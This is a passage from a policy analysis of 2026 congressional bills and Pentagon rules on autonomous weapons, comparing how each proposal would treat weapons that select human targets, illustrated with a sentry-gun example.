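The Pentagon has a reasonable case for refusing Anthropic's terms. Elected leaders answer to the public for the use of force, and a military that depended on each supplier's permission might find a system unavailable in the middle of a war. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security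 risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

The ruling was about the designation, not whether the directive adequately limits autonomous weapons. A supplier that wants a firm guarantee that its AI will not choose whom to kill still has to get it in a contract or hope that Congress writes it into law.

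## Bills of 2026 that would put these rules into law

Several members of Congress proposed legal limits on autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026. Their bills borrow heavily from the directive but differ on whether to distinguish weapons that select people from weapons that select objects. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York would ban weapons that select people by themselves unless Congress approved them. Senator Adam Schiff of California would keep the senior review, and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would treat people and objects alike. The proposals most likely to become law are in the annual defense authorization act. The Senate committee's version keeps the word "materiel" but loosens other conditions.

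### Gillibrand's ban and its exceptions

Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would forbid the Pentagon to "develop, procure, field, or employ" autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. Most of the exceptions come from the directive's list of exemptions. The bill would outlaw autonomous weapons outside that list, which now require senior approval.

Under the bill, supervised weapons could still select and engage materiel targets to defend occupied bases and crewed platforms, on nearly the same conditions as now. Autonomous weapons could also intercept surface-to-air missiles or apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. None of these exceptions covers a weapon that selects people, so even an autonomous heat ray that only drove intruders back would be illegal. The bill defines a materiel target as a weapon, munition, uncrewed system, military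 vehicle, vessel or aircraft, or "other military object," and adds that the term "does not include an individual."

The definition still permits some attacks that kill people. A supervised gun could select and shoot down a piloted enemy helicopter that was attacking a base, because the helicopter is a military aircraft. The definition lists uncrewed systems separately, which suggests that the drafters expected military vehicles, vessels and aircraft to have crews, though one could argue that the words about individuals protect the pilot.

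The bill is less clear about civilian vehicles and does not settle whether an object becomes military when fighters use it. A truck packed with explosives probably counts as a weapon, but an ordinary speedboat carrying fighters fits the definition less well.

The ban would also cover some weapons that select only objects, such as a drone that searches enemy territory for tanks or an American version of the Harpy, because neither intercepts an attack. In this respect Gillibrand would go further than the ICRC, which would let supervised autonomous weapons attack tanks and radars away from civilians.

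The bill also defines "local defense," which the directive does not. The term would mean defending a "specifically defined geographic defensive area" or a "high-value physical asset" for a specific, approved period. The Pentagon would have to decide in advance where and for how long a weapon may operate, but the bill sets no maximum for either, so officials could approve a zone 50 miles wide for a whole deployment.

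Gillibrand's bill drops the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. An uncrewed ship could not use an autonomous Aegis system against attacking aircraft, and Kallenborn's robot dog could not carry its cannon. But the bill's exception for defending against surface-to-air missiles does not require a crew or supervision, so an uncrewed aircraft could still defend itself against them.

The bill would still allow weapons whose operator selects each human target. It lists semi-autonomous weapons among its exceptions, although a ban on autonomous weapons would not otherwise cover them. The Secretary of Defense would therefore have to certify each new semi-autonomous weapon, apparently including ordinary guided missiles, and tell Congress 30 days before fielding it which exception applies. Congress would then see the exemption decisions that the reports it already receives seem to omit. But the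 bill does not define "specific target group," so it could bring back the confusion that the 2023 text was meant to end.

Gillibrand's bill also covers software that recommends targets, which mostly falls outside the directive. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve AI that supports lethal targeting before the military used it in operations. The people accountable for its use would need enough information to understand its recommendations, as far as technically feasible. The approval requirement would address much of the gap in senior review that systems like Maven expose.

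The Secretary could ask Congress to authorize a particular weapon despite the ban and explain in a classified annex why a semi-autonomous one could not do the job. The department's general counsel would have to certify that the weapon's intended use was lawful. Congress could then approve the weapon by a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The authorization would expire after three years. Elected politicians, rather than appointed officials and a general, would therefore decide whether to let a machine choose which people to attack, although they would receive the main arguments in secret.

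### Schiff's review and the rule for populated areas

Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, S. 4697, would keep the directive's two-stage review by the same senior officials and its exemptions, including the one for uncrewed vehicles. A weapon that selects people would still need approval, which the officials could grant. They would have to check that a weapon's design accounted for risks to civilians and "other protected entities," which could include soldiers who have surrendered, and that a designated commander could exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force.

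Schiff's bill adds a condition to the exemption for defending crewed platforms and occupied bases. A weapon whose engagement zone includes "densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure" would have to go through the review. The reviewers would have to certify that it could distinguish military targets from non-combatants and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings. The condition is a sensible response to the danger of automatic fire over a town, and it would apply even though the weapon selects only objects.

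The rule does not apply to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, so an armed robot in a city street could be exempt. It also might not have protected the airmen whom Patriot missiles killed in 2003, because a weapon could pass a test of whether it recognizes civilians and still mistake a friendly jet for a missile.

Another clause of the bill could weaken the populated-area rule. It exempts systems used only against incoming munitions from the review and most of the bill's other requirements when there is too little time for a person to authorize each interception and no death or serious injury is reasonably foreseeable. A program office could argue that a gun defending a base inside a city needs no review because its shells explode in the air. Patriot would probably not qualify for the exemption, because it also shoots at aircraft.

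The same clause lists "unmanned aircraft systems" as a separate item. Read literally, it would exempt drones themselves in those circumstances, though Schiff probably meant defenses against drones.

Schiff's rule on lost communications is wider than the 2012 one because it covers autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms as well as semi-autonomous ones. A drone that senior officials had approved to select its own targets would have to stop selecting new ones when its link failed, which would remove one of the main military reasons for autonomy. But the rule also mentions "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has previously selected. A program office might argue that an operator could select "enemy soldiers" as a class before launch, and that the drone could then keep finding and attacking them without a link. The drafters should rule out that reading.

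The bill's definition of an autonomous weapon is too broad. It covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention, so a fire-and-forget missile that uses AI could count as autonomous even if a soldier had chosen its target. Semi-autonomous weapons would be exempt only if they lacked the "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system," and such a missile might fail that test. Replacing "or" with "and" would fix most of this problem. The capability test would then improve on the directive, because a program office could no longer avoid review by promising not to use a drone's autonomous mode.

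### Kelly's test of supervision

Senator Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) bases its requirements on whether a human supervises the weapon. Before the Pentagon could field an autonomous weapon that selects and engages targets without supervision, its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify the weapon, and a team would have to test it against jamming, false signals and other enemy interference. The certification would be the same whether the weapon selects people or radars.

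A sentry gun that selected people while a guard watched would apparently not need this certification. It would still have to meet the bill's general requirements, such as controls that let the guard intervene where appropriate to the design. The bill also states that it does not prohibit supervised weapons that "intercept incoming threats," and it does not limit those threats to objects. But the Kelly bill would not repeal the directive, so the gun would still need senior review as long as the Pentagon kept that policy.

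An advantage of Kelly's bill is that it requires testing whether a weapon works, and retesting after any significant software update. But supervision is not evidence that a guard can recognize a surrender in time. The bill would help with that problem indirectly through a central record of failures and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting.

After Kelly proposed an amendment to the defense bill, Paul Lushenko of the nonprofit RegulatingAI supported putting such limits into law, calling the effort a "legal, moral, ethical imperative" (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2026).

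### A House bill on lethal force

Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill on July 17, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Their proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), concerns the decision to use a weapon "for an intentionally lethal purpose" and exempts missile defense. The quoted phrase may cover an attack on a crewed truck as well as one on a soldier, but not the interception of an empty drone. The bill's scope therefore depends more than the directive's on whether people are likely to die.

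The bill's main requirement is weak because it would accept human oversight, human approval or a human in the loop, and a guard watching a sentry gun might provide enough oversight. But for the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify any target using a source that was not exclusively AI-generated. If the guard had to do this before each shot, the gun could not fire at people on its own. The bill could clarify this by stating when verification must happen.

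### The Senate committee's defense bill

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) is the Armed Services Committee's version of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the Senate bill's provisions on autonomous weapons mainly to a bill by Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts of Kelly's proposal added. Gillibrand, Schiff and Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan had also introduced bills.

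The original Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), called for "continuous and rigorous human oversight." The committee replaced this with "appropriate human oversight," which is closer to the directive's flexible wording.

Section 1647 would put into law broadly the same checks as the directive's review, but would change who performs them. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, or someone else the Secretary designates, would verify each weapon after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whereas the directive requires three officials to approve it at each stage. The committee's text sets no minimum rank for the designee, so the Secretary could choose someone much less senior. The Arms Control Association describes the section as codifying the existing review, which is not accurate about who performs it.

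Some of the checks would be better. The first review would happen before prototyping or formal development, so officials could question a weapon earlier. The design would have to account for risks to non-targets in a way consistent with both the commander's intent and "the laws of war", so a developer could no longer answer a question about surrender by claiming the commander intended to attack every armed soldier. Each approval would expire after three years.

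However, a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would count as approved too. That clause omits the directive's warning about changes to a weapon's intended targets. A contractor might claim that a tank-hunting drone was still substantially similar after an update let it attack people. If the Pentagon kept the directive's rule on modifications, that rule would still require a new review.

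The committee keeps the word "materiel" and would exempt supervised weapons that select materiel targets if they intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, or if they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. A supervised gun that selected people would not fit either exception. But the committee drops "local defense" from the first exception, along with the list of what a weapon may defend, so a supervised weapon could qualify while protecting an empty warehouse or a distant convoy.

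Another exception covers weapons that home in on a target, including a human one, that a person "individually designated" before or at launch. The directive also allows the person to designate a specific target group.

Section 1647's exceptions would also be broader than the directive's exemptions, which remove only the senior review. The section would exempt the excepted weapons from its whole policy and its requirements on accuracy, testing and human judgment. The directive's own requirements would still apply, but the Pentagon could change those without asking Congress. It would be better to exempt these weapons only from the review.

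### What the House committee proposes

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill on June 4, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09. The updated policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and stops the use of force.

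Those requirements concern responsibility, not the type of target. The Pentagon could meet them by naming a commander responsible for a gun that selects human targets, and it could keep or change the exclusion of human targets from the exemptions. The Senate committee's version is much more detailed and would leave the Pentagon less freedom.

### One sentry gun under each proposal

Suppose the Army wants a gun to defend a base, with software that chooses which intruders to shoot. A guard could stop the gun but would not choose its targets. The table shows what each proposal would add or change in this case if enacted as written.

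| Rule | Could the Army field the gun? | Who would decide? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive | Yes, after senior review or a waiver | Three senior officials at each stage, or the Deputy Secretary for a waiver |
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | No, unless Congress authorizes it | Congress, by joint resolution |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | Yes, after senior review | The same three officials at each stage |
| Kelly, S. 4682 | Yes, with no new certification if the guard supervises | The reviewers under the directive |
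| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Probably only if someone verifies each target during the first five years | A commander or operator, for each target |
| Senate committee, S. 4784 | Yes, after review | One under secretary or a designee |
| House committee | Depends on the updated directive | The Pentagon |

If the guard selected each intruder, the gun would be semi-autonomous, and even Gillibrand's bill would allow it after certification. If the gun also shot down drones by itself, it might not fit the bill's exception for semi-autonomous weapons, which excludes any with an autonomous mode. The same wording in the directive could send such a gun to senior review, but in the bill it could make the gun illegal. The drafters should therefore expressly allow weapons that combine the two modes in this way.

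### Objections to putting the rules into law

The Pentagon's leaders have reason to dislike the stricter bills. Hegseth put speed ahead of caution in his January memorandum, and the United States argued in its submission to the UN for judging each weapon in its intended setting. Gillibrand's ban would bar the department from even developing a weapon that selects people until Congress approved it. If an enemy fielded such weapons first, the United States might need years to catch up. An exception for research would answer much of this objection without letting troops use the weapons.

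Companies could object that a ban on development and purchase would close off the American market before anyone had shown what the weapons could do. Gillibrand's requirement to certify every semi-autonomous weapon might also delay ordinary missiles, a serious drawback in a rule aimed mainly at autonomous weapons. But clear legal limits would help suppliers, who would not have to negotiate the same question in each contract.

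Basumallik and colleagues warn that detailed rules could become too rigid or out of date. They suggest that Congress consider letting the Pentagon waive parts of the policy and making the rules expire after one or two years unless lawmakers renew them. They also note that the Senate committee's text does not address the directive's existing waiver, leaving unclear whether it would still apply. The Deputy Secretary cannot normally waive a statute by citing a directive.

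Tan argues that the Pentagon's definitions need an update, not an overhaul. If Congress copied them into law without resolving what happens when a selected group scatters, the law would leave that question open. The department could still issue guidance, but it could no longer change the definitions by itself.

Advocates of stricter rules object that the committee's text would do too little. The Arms Control Association notes that the text largely endorses the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and calls on the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The text also relies on the operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

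ARI wants Congress to set a minimum time for a human operator to consider an attack, with exclusions for time-critical defenses and a waiver for operational commanders. It argues that without at least a few seconds to think, an operator can end up approving attacks automatically. A minimum time would address a weakness in the selection rule that Gillibrand's and Schiff's bills largely leave in place, although Schiff's would let testers examine whether operators have enough time.

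### Where the defense bill stands

The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 in June (Breaking Defense, 2026). On July 14, a motion to move toward debating it in the full Senate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Supporters made a new motion on July 27.

Congress had not finished the bill by the fall. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees on October 6. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate spending bill, still referred to the policy bill by its Senate number. Lawmakers were considering new chip export controls for the defense bill as late as December 3, according to The Washington Sun.

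There is no sign that Congress had enacted the bill by early December 2026. The final text could follow either committee's version or leave out autonomous weapons. If negotiators chose the House committee's approach, the Pentagon would still decide whether a weapon that selects people needs senior review.
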